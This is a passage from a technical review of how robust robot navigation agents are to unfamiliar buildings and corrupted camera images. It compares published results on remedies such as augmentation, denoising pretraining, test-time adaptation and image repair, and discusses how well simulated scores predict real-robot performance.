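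Instructions for new buildings were no less similar to the training instructions than those for familiar buildings, according to two standard measures of shared wording. Agents followed an instruction better if it resembled one from training, but at the same level of resemblance they still did better in familiar buildings.

The agent might also have memorised the network of viewpoints and connections in each training building. To check, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with zeros in place of its image features, so that it had only the instruction and the available routes. It succeeded in 38.5% of episodes in familiar buildings and 41.0% in new ones, without the usual advantage in familiar buildings.

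That left the images. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent's design and changed only its description of each view. The standard description was 2,048 numbers from near the end of a ResNet. The alternatives were closer to lists of what the view contained. Success rates in percent were:

| Description of each view | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet features | 56.1 | 47.5 |
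| Probabilities of the 1,000 ImageNet categories | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| Areas of 152 kinds of detected object | 55.9 | 50.0 |
| Areas of 42 semantic categories, predicted by a network | 52.6 | 53.3 |
| Areas of 42 semantic categories, from human labels | 55.6 | 56.2 |

They conclude that the agent had learned low-level details of appearance that don't carry over to other buildings. Each building has its own style, so an agent can learn what a staircase looks like in one house and fail to recognise one in the next. Listing only how much of the view is staircase leaves out the style.

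Success rates in new buildings support this better than the gap between familiar and new buildings does. With ImageNet probabilities, the gap almost disappeared, but mainly because success in familiar buildings fell by 9 points, while success in new ones rose by less than one point. The predicted semantic categories are stronger evidence. They raised success in new buildings by 5.8 points and, more importantly, the network computed them from the same ResNet features, so the agent did better with less information about the view.

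Style may not be the only reason for the result, since a shorter description also leaves less to memorise. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the 1,000 ImageNet probabilities gave a smaller gap than the 152 object areas.

On city streets, an agent did better in new areas with image features that hold more low-level detail, so such detail is not always a problem. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) tested different image features on Touchdown, a set of instructions for finding a place in a city. In areas where it had not trained, the agent completed 8.8% of the tasks with the standard features, taken from near the end of a ResNet, and 14.9% with features from an earlier layer, which holds more low-level detail. Perhaps the outdoor task needs detail that the later layers discard. The agent completed 9.5% with no images,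 so the standard features did not help in new areas.

Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) had already found, in *Are You Looking?*, that indoor agents could do as well in new buildings without images. They trained two of the best VLN agents of the time with and without image features. In one comparison, Speaker-Follower succeeded in 29.0% of episodes in new buildings with images and 35.2% without them. In familiar buildings, images raised its success from 34.1% to 40.4%. Self-Monitoring, with its better training method, did about equally well in new buildings with images (40.5%) and without (39.7%).

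Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of moves available at each viewpoint. If an instruction calls for a left turn at the couch and only one connection leads left, the agent doesn't need to see the couch. An agent in continuous space has no such list of connections, so these results probably overstate how well it could navigate without a camera.

The images were still useful. Hu and colleagues ran Self-Monitoring agents in pairs and averaged their scores for each action. In new buildings, two agents with images succeeded in 43.5% of episodes and two without images in 41.0%, but a mixed pair reached 46.9%. The agent with images must have learned something that the other lacked, even though this barely showed in its own success rate.

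### PointNav without a camera

A PointNav agent with a perfect position sensor can reach most goals without vision. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that sensed only their own position and heading. These agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in 18 scanned buildings outside their training set. An earlier agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, reached it in 94.0%. The routes were up to 30 m long, and each was at least 10% longer than the straight line to the goal.

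The blind agents mostly felt their way along walls. They had no collision sensor, but when a forward command didn't move them as expected, they had probably hit something. Wijmans and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell from an agent's internal state, with 98% accuracy, whether its last action had caused a collision. When the researchers limited the agents' memory to the current step, success fell to almost zero, and performance kept improving until memory covered about 1,000 steps.

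Vision still makes the routes much shorter. The blind agents' SPL was 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for the agent with depth. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average route efficiency of 0.66 without vision and 0.88 with it.

These agents had far more practice than RobustNav's, about 2 billion training steps in 483 scenes, and could take up to 2,000 steps per episode. The paper that introduced the Habitat simulator, *Habitat* (2019), allows a closer comparison because it gave all its learned agents 75 million steps, the same as RobustNav's PointNav agents. Success rates in percent on two sets of scanned buildings were:

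| Sensor besides position and heading | Gibson | Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 35 |
| Colour camera | 64 | 42 |
| Depth camera | 89 | 69 |

With this much training, a colour camera added only 2 to 7 points. Much of a PointNav agent's success can evidently come from the position sensor.

RobustNav's colour-only agent also had a position sensor, but under spatter it succeeded in only 33.6% of episodes, about half the rate of Habitat's blind agent on Gibson. Corrupted vision may therefore be worse than no vision. A blind agent has to learn to navigate without images. RobustNav's agent always had clean images in training, so it learned to rely on them and had little reason to learn to navigate without them. When mud spatters the image, the agent still has the information it needs to navigate blind, but it hasn't learned to navigate with that information alone.

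The buildings, routes and turning angles differed between these experiments, so this is a suggestive comparison and not a measurement. RobustNav's limit of 300 steps probably isn't the main reason for the low score. Its longest route takes about 39 forward moves. At the blind agents' average efficiency of 0.66, that would become

$$39 / 0.66 \approx 59$$

moves, leaving about 240 steps for turns and collisions.

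Training an agent without a camera in RobustNav's apartments could settle the question. Blacking out the existing agent's images would not be a substitute, because the agent never saw black frames in training either.

A blind agent's score would also help interpret the other results. RobustNav's agent succeeded in 94.4% of episodes in low light. That would be good evidence that the agent could still see what it needed if a blind agent reached only 40% in the same apartments, but very weak evidence if a blind agent reached 90%.

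### What four recent VLN agents respond to

In 2026, Makowski and colleagues studied CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA, which all contain large vision-language models. Nobody knows which spurious cues these agents may have learned, so the researchers couldn't pick a cue in advance and change it, such as the color of a wall. Instead, they looked for the parts of an image that affected each agent's next actions.

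They picked 200 decision points from VLN episodes and marked by hand the image regions that mattered for choosing the next move. Then they blurred groups of image patches, ran the agent again, and measured how far its planned path shifted:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left[\,e_j + \lambda\,\theta_j\,\right]$$

Here $h$ is the number of actions the agent plans ahead, $e_j$ is the squared error in its position after action $j$, $\theta_j$ is the change in its heading, and $\lambda$ puts turns and forward steps on a common scale. A patch's score is the average $\delta$ over all blurs that included it.

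The table shows what share of the highest-scoring pixels lay inside the regions that people had marked, in percent:

| Agent | Top 1% of pixels | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 66 | 52 | 41 | 36 |
| AwareVLN | 60 | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| DualVLN | 55 | 49 | 43 | 39 |
| NaVILA | 48 | 42 | 37 | 34 |

Makowski and colleagues put the overlap at roughly 40% to 60%. They conclude that the agents are about as sensitive to regions people consider irrelevant as to relevant ones, and suggest that spurious correlations or too little variety in the training data may be the cause.

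All four agents respond to the marked regions more than chance would predict. Pixels chosen at random would overlap with those regions by less than 50%. For CorrectNav, 36% of the top half of the pixels lay in marked regions, so those regions covered at least 18% of the average image, and at most 36% if the bottom half was no richer in marked pixels than the top half. Random pixels would therefore overlap by 18% to 36%, compared with 66% for CorrectNav's top 1%. For NaVILA, the same reasoning gives 17% to 34% for random pixels, compared with 48% for its top 1%.

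The rest of their sensitivity may have other causes besides spurious cues. People asked what matters for "stop by the window" will tend to mark the window, but the agent may also need to see the floor in front of it and the edges of a doorway, which are useful in any building. Makowski and colleagues propose checking whether the unmarked regions include paths that the robot could take. If they do, some of the agent's apparent mistakes are actually omissions in the annotations.

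The blur itself could also cause some of the effect, because a patch of blur in an otherwise sharp image is unusual. The ImageNet experiment showed that an unfamiliar alteration can strongly affect a network even when it removes little useful information. The result also depends on the method. CorrectNav's overlap for the top 1% was 66% when its actions were compared before and after a blur, but 52% with a technique that mathematically traces the agent's output back to the pixels.

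Changed actions don't necessarily lead to failure, either. CorrectNav recovered from many of them in the blurred-memory test, perhaps by using the instruction and its current view. The test measures how much an agent needs its old images, but not which objects or colours in them it uses.

It is still reasonable to suspect that agents rely on spurious cues, but neither blurring nor a drop in performance under RobustNav's corruptions can confirm it, because both kinds of change may also hide useful information. Researchers could instead edit the unmarked regions that affect an agent most without hiding anything useful, for example by changing the colour of a sofa beside the route. If the agent then went through a different door, they would have found a spurious cue.

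## Methods for making agents more robust

Language-based augmentation needs a description of the spurious cue, but nobody can list every way a camera might fail, so most methods for handling corrupted images try to work without a description of the fault. Researchers can change how the agent is trained, let its network adapt after deployment, or repair each image before the agent receives it. Changing the training adds little or no computation on the robot, but designers have to prepare the agent for faults they haven't seen. Adaptation and image repair can respond to the fault that occurs, but both can also worsen the performance of an agent that was already navigating well.

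Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried changes to training and adjustment after delivery on their colour-only PointNav agent. Success rates in percent, at severity 5 for blur and spatter, were:

| Version of the agent | Clean | Narrower view | Defocus blur | Camera crack | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 98.8 | 42.5 | 75.9 | 82.1 | 33.6 |
| Data augmentation | 98.5 | 71.7 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 23.9 |
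| Action prediction, before adapting | 98.5 | 45.7 | 83.4 | 72.7 | 20.4 |
| Action prediction, after adapting | 37.3 | 32.9 | 41.0 | 57.9 | 14.2 |
| Rotation prediction, before adapting | 98.7 | 45.0 | 32.2 | 67.1 | 23.5 |
| Rotation prediction, after adapting | 94.6 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| Basic, retrained with rewards | – | 72.9 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 91.8 |

The adapting agents could practice without rewards for the number of steps in RobustNav's calibration budget. The agent in the last row had the same number of steps, but with rewards.

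### Varying the training images

Chattopadhyay and colleagues augmented the training data by randomly cropping, shifting and recolouring the images. A doorway might appear larger in one image, further left in another and bluish in a third, so the agent couldn't rely on exact sizes, positions or colours.

Domain randomisation, which Phone2Proc used, changes the simulated scene itself, before the agent's images are rendered. It can vary floor friction as well as textures, lamps and furniture, so the agent can practise on slippery floors, which no image filter can imitate. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention it as a common approach but did not test it.

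Augmentation raised success with the narrower view from 42.5% to 71.7%, probably because the agent had trained on cropped images. An agent retrained with rewards and a narrow camera succeeded only slightly more often, but its successful routes were more direct (an average efficiency of 0.85, compared with 0.76). Augmentation also raised success by 5 to 6 points with blur or a cracked lens, and it barely reduced performance on clean images.

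Under spatter, however, success fell from 33.6% to 23.9%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note this exception without explaining it. The two agents that learned to predict actions or rotations also did worse than the basic agent under spatter before they adapted, scoring 20.4% and 23.5%. It seems unlikely that three such different additions would all do similar harm, so the basic agent may instead have happened to learn to handle spatter unusually well. Each result before adaptation appears to come from a single trained agent, so training several agents with each method would help separate the effect of augmentation from luck.

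### Pretraining on noisy images

Augmentation leaves RobustNav's image encoder as it was. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Denoising Masked Visual Pretraining for Robust Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, replaced the encoder with one that had learned to remove noise. Their agent, RDMAE-Nav, gets its encoder like this:

1. A simulated robot wanders at random through the 60 training apartments and collects 60,000 images.
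2. A program adds Gaussian noise to each image, which means an independent random error for every pixel. It then cuts the image into 196 patches and hides three quarters of them.
3. The encoder turns the remaining patches into a list of features, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the whole clean image from those features.
4. After this pretraining, Peng and colleagues discard the decoder and freeze the encoder. The rest of the agent then learns to navigate on clean images for 75 million steps, as RobustNav's agent did.

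Pretraining minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(h\,\|\,h') + D_{\text{KL}}(h'\,\|\,h)\right]$$

where $x_i$ is a pixel of the clean image and $\hat{x}_i$ its reconstruction. The second term compares the encoder's features for the clean image, $h$, with those for the noisy one, $h'$, and pushes them to be alike. Its weight, $\alpha$, is 0.1.

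Peng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Success rates in percent were:

| Agent | Clean | Spatter | Speckle noise | Camera crack | Narrower view | Defocus blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNav, basic | 98.8 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 82.1 | 42.5 | 75.9 | 95.7 |
| RDMAE-Nav | 94.1 | 89.3 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 54.4 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| RDMAE-Nav without feature matching | 89.1 | 78.2 | 57.8 | 67.2 | 45.1 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
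| RDMAE-Nav without denoising | 92.4 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 49.0 | 31.6 | 67.4 | 79.3 |

RDMAE-Nav's 89.3% success rate under spatter is close to the 91.8% that RobustNav's agent reached after training with rewards in spattered apartments. Without denoising, the new encoder did far worse than RobustNav's original encoder, so the new design doesn't explain the result. The agent's robustness comes with a drop of nearly 5 points in its success rate on clean images.

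Peng and colleagues suggest that denoising helps so much with spatter and speckle because both are close to Gaussian noise. This is almost exactly true of speckle, which is Gaussian noise scaled by brightness. At ImageNet-C's strongest setting, speckle gives a pale wall a typical error of 0.48, close to the pretraining noise of 0.5. RDMAE-Nav follows RobustNav's rule against training on the test corruptions, but its speckle score is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar faults.

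Denoising raised success under defocus blur from 67.4% to 92.8%. This result is better evidence because blur smooths an image rather than roughening it as noise does. Heavy noise hides fine detail, so the encoder may have learned to rely on large shapes, which also survive blur.

With the narrower view, RDMAE-Nav trails RobustNav's augmented agent by 17 points, even though its encoder also trained on cropped images. Some of those crops kept only a fifth of the picture, about as much as the narrow camera captures. But RDMAE-Nav's policy trained only on full views, so it may misjudge distances when everything looks twice as large, even if the encoder handles cropped images well. RobustNav's augmented agent trained on crops while learning to navigate, so its policy could learn to adjust for them.

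### A memory made of spiking units

An agent could also resist corruption in the part of its network that remembers. SpikingNav, by Zhang and colleagues, has spiking units in both its image encoder and its memory. At each step, the memory updates like this:

$$v_t = \lambda u_{t-1} + W_h u_{t-1} + W_r r_t$$

$$u_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v_t \text{ reaches the threshold} \\ v_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

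Here $r_t$ contains the features of the current image and goal, $u_{t-1}$ is the memory left from the previous step, and $\lambda$ sets how fast old content fades. The matrices $W_h$ and $W_r$ are learned. A unit that reaches the threshold fires and resets to zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the total disturbance from corrupted images stays smaller than every unit's distance from the threshold, the same units fire as with clean images, and the change in the agent's action scores stays within a limit. But the agent chooses its actions from $u_t$, which still contains the disturbance, so small errors reach the decision. The proof also doesn't show that mud on the lens causes a disturbance this small.

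To find out which part helped, they replaced the encoder and the memory separately in a conventional ObjectNav agent. The corrupted column averages RobustNav's seven visual corruptions, and all figures are success rates in percent:

| Agent | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 31.05 | 8.45 |
| Spiking encoder only | 30.70 | 9.58 |
| Spiking memory only | 31.00 | 10.20 |
| Both (SpikingNav) | 34.12 | 13.71 |

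Each replacement alone adds 1 to 2 points under corruption, and both together add 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two parts complement each other. The full agent also scores 3 points higher on clean images, a gain neither part achieved alone, so some of its lead may come from a lucky training run. Zhang and colleagues say they reimplemented the conventional agent themselves, yet its ObjectNav scores match RobustNav's published ones to two decimal places. If they reused those scores, small differences in training could also have contributed to the lead.

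The spiking encoder isn't more robust in general. As an image classifier, it averaged 31.3% accuracy on corrupted photographs, compared with 34.4% for the conventional encoder. Any advantage SpikingNav has must come from how its parts work together over an episode. It also takes less efficient routes in PointNav when the images are uncorrupted, with an SPL of 72.9% against 82.1%.

Even with the improvement, the agent fails in 86% of corrupted ObjectNav episodes. Its other advantage is that it needs less than a quarter of the arithmetic per step. It is still slow on a chip built for spiking networks, where the encoder took 2.13 billion cycles per image at 625 MHz, or about 3.4 seconds.

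### Training on the test corruptions

The most direct preparation for a dirty lens is to train with one. Jiang and colleagues did this with ETPNav, the VLN agent that predicts its waypoints from depth, using part of Room-to-Room. They compared several ways of doing it:

- **Augmentation per frame** picks a new corruption for every image, and mixes in clean images.
- **Augmentation per episode** keeps one corruption for the whole route. One version picks the corruptions that the agent handles worst more often, and another applies them at higher severity.
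- **Distillation** uses an agent that has already had augmentation as a teacher. A student receives corrupted images and learns to choose the right actions, match the teacher's action probabilities and produce similar internal features.
- **Adapters** are small trainable layers inside the otherwise frozen image and depth encoders. They start at zero, so the agent is unchanged at first, and learn to add a correction to the features.

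The table gives average retention of success rate:

| Remedy for ETPNav | Image corruptions | Depth corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation per frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Per episode, favouring weak spots | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Per episode, higher severity | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Without any remedy, ETPNav's depth retention was 0.62, so adapters and distillation recovered most of the loss. The adapters failed on colour images, with success between 14% and 30% under every corruption. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a poor fit between the adapters and the colour encoder, which has a different design from the depth encoder. Since the backbone stays frozen, an engineer could presumably use the depth adapters without the colour ones.

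Jiang and colleagues argue that training works better when a corruption lasts the whole episode, because ETPNav can then update its map consistently. Their detailed results are too erratic to support this. Switching from per-frame to per-episode augmentation raised the success rate from 33% to 59% with random depth noise but lowered it from 51% to 25% with missing depth data. Favouring the weak spots then reduced success with random noise to 38%. These swings suggest that the differences of a few hundredths between the augmentation methods are mostly due to chance.

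The retention figures also don't measure whether the remedies reduced success on clean images. Each figure is the success rate on corrupted images divided by 65%, the untreated agent's success rate on clean images. If augmentation had lowered clean success to 60%, the figures would be the same.

A larger problem is that ETPNav was trained on the same types of corruption that Jiang and colleagues tested it on, which RobustNav advises against. ETPNav's result of 0.94 shows that it can learn to handle eight known corruptions, which is useful to an engineer who knows which ones to expect, but it doesn't show that the agent would handle a new one. Jiang and colleagues could test this with their own benchmark by leaving one corruption out of training at a time and testing the agent on it.

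### Adapting without rewards

Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD), a method by Hansen and colleagues, lets an agent keep learning after deployment. During ordinary training, the agent's image-processing layers also learn a side task whose correct answers can be generated automatically. After deployment, the agent receives no rewards but can still generate these answers, so it continues training on the side task alone. The hope is that features that help with the side task on corrupted images will also help with navigation.

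Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried two side tasks. In action prediction, the network receives two successive images, $o_t$ and $o_{t+1}$, and has to work out which action, $a_t$, came between them. In rotation prediction, a program turns an image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and the network has to identify the angle, $\phi$. In their usual form, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{action}} = -\log p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad L_{\text{rotation}} = -\log p(\phi \mid o_t \text{ turned by } \phi)$$

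Each loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct answer.

Adapting with rotation prediction raised success under spatter from 23.5% to 61.1%. The basic agent improved from 33.6% to 91.8% when it adapted with rewards for the same number of steps. Measured from the basic agent's starting score, rotation prediction achieved about 47% of that improvement. Under blur, it raised success from 32.2% to 79.2%, but the adapted agent finished only 3 points above the basic one because learning to predict rotation had lowered its score before adaptation. With a cracked lens, the adapted agent finished 22 points below the basic one.

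Adapting with action prediction lowered success in every condition. Even in apartments with clean images, success fell from 98.5% to 37.3%. Neither side task measures whether the agent still navigates well. As the image-processing layers change, the layers that choose actions can receive features that no longer mean what they did in training, and no reward corrects the mismatch. An agent that starts getting stuck will also collect repeated images of the same wall, which are poor training data.

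Piriyajitakonkij, Yadav and colleagues had a similar problem with other methods that retrain a network during use. The agents collapsed if changes accumulated over many episodes, so the researchers restored the original network at the start of each episode. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe no such reset for RobustNav's adapting agents. Adding one would be a simple way to test whether accumulated changes caused action prediction to fail.

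### Adjusting the image statistics

An agent can also adapt without retraining. *Seeing Through Uncertainty* (Piriyajitakonkij, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) introduced FEP-Nav, which combines two familiar components, a normalisation layer and a decoder. The name refers to the free energy principle, a theory of how brains predict what they sense.

A normalisation layer rescales each feature $z$ inside the image encoder:

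$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ normally come from the training images, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. In a dim room, $z$ may be far below the values that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe. FEP-Nav instead measures $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on the current image. If dim light halves every value of a feature, it halves the mean and the standard deviation as well, and the halving cancels out:

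$$\frac{z/2 - \mu/2}{\sigma/2} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A decoder then turns the adjusted features back into an image. It has learned to produce only clean images, so its output tends to be brighter and less noisy than the camera's. The encoder processes this reconstruction again, using the original training statistics, and the policy acts on the result.

The test agent was a PointNav agent with a perfect position sensor and about as much training as that of Wijmans and colleagues. It faced 994 episodes in 14 unfamiliar buildings. The table compares it with DUA, an earlier method that has no decoder and uses a running average of the statistics over recent images. Success rates in percent were:

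| Condition | No adaptation | DUA | FEP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Speckle noise | 67 | 94 | 94 |
| Low light | 70 | 92 | 92 |
| Spatter | 71 | 93 | 96 |
| Rain | 23 | 83 | 89 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 92 | 83 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 93 | 86 |
| Random colour changes | 81 | 81 | 95 |
| Random dark frames | 91 | 76 | 97 |

Adjusting the statistics evidently works well for such a simple method. DUA alone recovers most of the loss under six of the eight corruptions. It does worse than no adaptation when frames go dark at random, because an average over recent images suits neither the dark frames nor the bright ones. FEP-Nav avoids this problem because it uses the current image's statistics.

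Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues conclude that the decoder adds a further benefit because the full FEP-Nav averages 92%, compared with 89% for a version without the decoder. But that version's scores are identical to DUA's, so it probably also used running averages instead of each image's own statistics. When they combined the decoder with running averages, the average fell to 85%, below DUA. The full system's advantage may therefore come entirely from using each image's own statistics. Testing a version with those statistics and no decoder would show whether it does.

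FEP-Nav does worse than DUA under both kinds of blur. Rescaling can undo a change in brightness or contrast, but it can't restore edges that blur has erased, and the decoder may soften the image further.

### Adaptation in vision-and-language navigation

VLN researchers have mostly studied adaptation to unfamiliar buildings, not to corrupted images. Many of their methods try to make the agent more confident. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent gives to action $a$, its uncertainty is the entropy

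$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

and the method adjusts the network to lower it. This needs no feedback, but it strengthens a mistaken preference just as readily as a correct one. After a wrong turn, the agent then trains on images from a route it should never have taken.

In *Turning Adaptation into Assets*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on REVERIE, a set of high-level instructions to go to a place and identify an object there, and found little benefit. Tent lowered the success rate of one agent, HAMT, from 30.4% to 23.7% on the test set and made almost no difference to DUET, a better agent.

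These results can be fragile. Hu and colleagues report that another method, FSTTA, raised DUET's success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 47.0% to 54.2%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran the developers' released code on the same agent and episodes and got an average of 46.9% over three random episode orders. A single run is weak evidence because an agent that learns as it goes has a different history under each order.

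Hu and colleagues propose IDEA, which stores what the agent learns in each place. It trains four extra input vectors, called a prompt, until the statistics of the agent's internal features resemble those from training, and it stores up to 32 prompts. In a new place, it blends the stored prompts whose places had the most similar statistics, and trains a new one only if the blend doesn't reduce the mismatch enough. IDEA raised DUET's success rate from 47.0% to 56.9%. Most of this gain came from adapting during the episode, as success was only 47.5% with prompts from other episodes and no further adaptation. IDEA adjusts feature statistics, as FEP-Nav does, so it might also help with corrupted images, but Hu and colleagues did not test that.

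Another option is to ask people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Less, Adapting Better*, designed FETA to do this sparingly:

1. After each episode, FETA calculates how much the agent's uncertainty rose and fell along the route. It asks about the episode only if the fluctuation was large compared with recent episodes.
2. It picks the one step at which a small change in the action scores would have changed the uncertainty most.
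3. A person answers yes or no to whether the action at that step was helpful.
4. After a yes, FETA makes the agent more confident at that step. After a no, it makes the agent less confident, which gives the other actions a better chance next time.

If $r$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the size of the correction depends on

$$|r - p(a)|^{0.6}$$

If the agent gave its action a probability of 0.9, feedback that the action was wrong has a weight of 0.94, while feedback that it was right has a weight of only 0.25 because the agent has less to learn from it.

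On REVERIE, FETA raised DUET's success rate in unfamiliar buildings from 47.0% to 68.3%. FETA needed 2,475 answers to do this, about seven for every ten episodes, which is still a lot to ask of a robot's owner. Gains were much smaller in continuous space, where FETA raised ETPNav's success rate from 57% to 59%.

The simulator generated the answers, giving a yes if the action had brought the agent closer to the goal. Wang and colleagues compared 90 of these answers with people's judgments, and 79% matched. They also flipped answers at random and found that FETA still helped when only 60% were correct. People's mistakes may be less random, for instance if they consistently approve of a wrong turn that looks sensible. FETA's feedback doesn't depend on clean images, so it is a reasonable candidate for a robot with a dirty lens, but nobody has tried it on one.

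### Repairing the image

FlowDec, the image-repair network by Zhang and Chen, leaves the navigation agent itself unchanged. It relies on flow matching, a way of generating images by moving gradually from random noise to a picture. An encoder first compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers. If $z_0$ is a list of random numbers and $z_1$ the compressed clean image, the points on the straight line between them are

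$$z_t = t\,z_1 + (1-t)\,z_0$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The direction of travel is $z_1 - z_0$ all the way along. A network learns to predict this direction from $z_t$, $t$ and an altered copy of the image. During use, the clean image is unknown, but the network can follow its own predictions from noise to a plausible clean version.

The altered copies come from general-purpose augmentation methods and not from the corruptions in the test. For each new camera image, FlowDec works as follows:

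1. It compresses the corrupted image and mixes it with random noise, in the proportion 5% image to 95% noise. Starting from this mixture instead of pure noise saves time and keeps the result closer to what the camera recorded.
2. The network moves the mixture towards a clean image, guided by the corrupted one.
3. FlowDec subtracts the result from the previous repaired image and checks whether the difference fits the robot's last action. It knows the usual differences for a forward step, a left turn and a right turn from 2.4 million pairs of clean images.
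4. If the difference fits, the repaired image goes to the agent. Otherwise FlowDec repairs the image again, this time also using the last action and the corruption that it removed from the previous image. If the second version fits better, it blends the two and gives the better one more weight.

The measure of fit in step 3 is

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{(\Delta_k - \mu_{a,k})^2}{\sigma_{a,k}^2}}$$

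where $\Delta_k$ is the difference in the $k$-th of $d$ numbers, and $\mu_{a,k}$ and $\sigma_{a,k}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that difference for action $a$. The second repair happens when $w$ is 0.25 or more. FlowDec avoids using the previous image every time because one bad repair could then spoil all the later ones.

Zhang and Chen tested FlowDec with NaVid under the six corruptions that harmed the agent most. FlowDec raised average success from about 21.6% to 27.0% on Room-to-Room, a relative gain of 25% over NaVid without repair, and from about 30.7% to 33.6% on Room-Across-Room, a relative gain of 9%. It recovered roughly 28% of the success NaVid had lost to corruption on the first dataset and 19% on the second. On clean images, it lowered success by half a percentage point or less.

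Other repair methods often made navigation worse. SCUNet, a standard network for removing unknown noise, raised NaVid's Room-to-Room success under Gaussian noise from 21.4% to 25.8%. But it lowered success under JPEG compression from 28.0% to 18.8%, and under reduced contrast NaVid never succeeded. On Room-Across-Room, NaVid's average success with SCUNet over the six corruptions was 22.9%, about 8 points lower than with no repair. Two methods based on diffusion, a slower way of generating images from noise, also lowered success under JPEG compression on both datasets.

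The same risk appears in PointNav. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues tested MPRNet, a restoration network trained on pairs of clean and degraded images. It beat FEP-Nav under defocus blur (92% success against 83%) and motion blur (96% against 86%). In simulated rain, the agent succeeded in 24% of episodes with MPRNet, barely more than the 23% it achieved unaided. MPRNet had trained on rain, but the simulator's rain was apparently too different for that training to help much.

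Zhang and Chen attribute FlowDec's advantage to consistency between frames. NaVid bases its decisions on the images it has received so far, so a wall that looks different from one repaired image to the next could confuse it. To measure consistency, they compared successive frames after allowing for the robot's movement, and FlowDec had the smallest average error. But inconsistency can't explain SCUNet's worst failures. Under reduced contrast and JPEG compression, SCUNet's images were exactly as consistent as the unrepaired ones, yet NaVid did much worse with them. SCUNet must have removed or distorted something within each image that NaVid needed.

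Repair also takes time at every step. FlowDec adds 173 ms to NaVid's 370 ms, or about 12 seconds over a typical 70-step episode. The two diffusion methods add 588 and 1,411 ms. Zhang and Chen ran their experiments on a powerful desktop graphics card, so the delay would probably be longer on a robot's own computer. FEP-Nav's extra processing takes 45 ms per image on a computer designed for robots.

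## Whether simulated robustness scores predict results on real robots

Nearly all the success rates for these remedies come from simulators. How useful they are for judging a real robot depends on what an engineer wants to learn.

Predicting the size of a loss is the hardest use of simulated robustness scores. If mud on the lens lowers an agent's score by 30 points in simulation, it should lower it by about 30 points in a real home. Ranking agents by robustness is easier, because a simulator could double every loss and still rank them correctly. Finding out which faults matter, for example whether a dark room is a bigger problem than a smeared lens, is easier still.

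To check whether simulation predicts how much a fault lowers an agent's success rate on a real robot, researchers need the same agent's success rates with and without the fault, both in simulation and on the robot. They have rarely measured all four rates. Most robot trials either include no deliberate fault or have too few runs to measure the drop.

### Correlation between simulated and real scores

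The usual measure of agreement between simulated and real results comes from *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), which tested agents without corrupting their camera images. The researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three arrangements, scanned each one and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine PointNav agents then each attempted the same 15 routes three times in simulation and three times on a LoCoBot robot. The 405 runs on the robot took about 40 hours.

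If $s_i$ is agent $i$'s score in simulation and $r_i$ its score on the robot, the sim-to-real correlation is

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(r_i - \bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the averages over all agents. A value of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means there is no such relationship. The measure ignores the size of the scores. If every agent did 30 points worse on the robot, the correlation would still be 1.

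With the settings of the 2019 Habitat challenge, the correlation between results in simulation and on the real robot was 0.60 for success weighted by path length (SPL) and 0.18 for success rate. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely.

Much of the mismatch came from how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, whereas a real LoCoBot stops when its bumper touches something. Agents learned to use the sliding to get around corners. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, which could pass through the wall, so some routes came out shorter than the shortest possible path.

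Turning sliding off raised the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for SPL. Ranking the agents by SPL put 5 of the 36 pairs in opposite orders in simulation and reality, down from 9. The average gap between simulated and real SPL shrank from 0.14 to 0.05.

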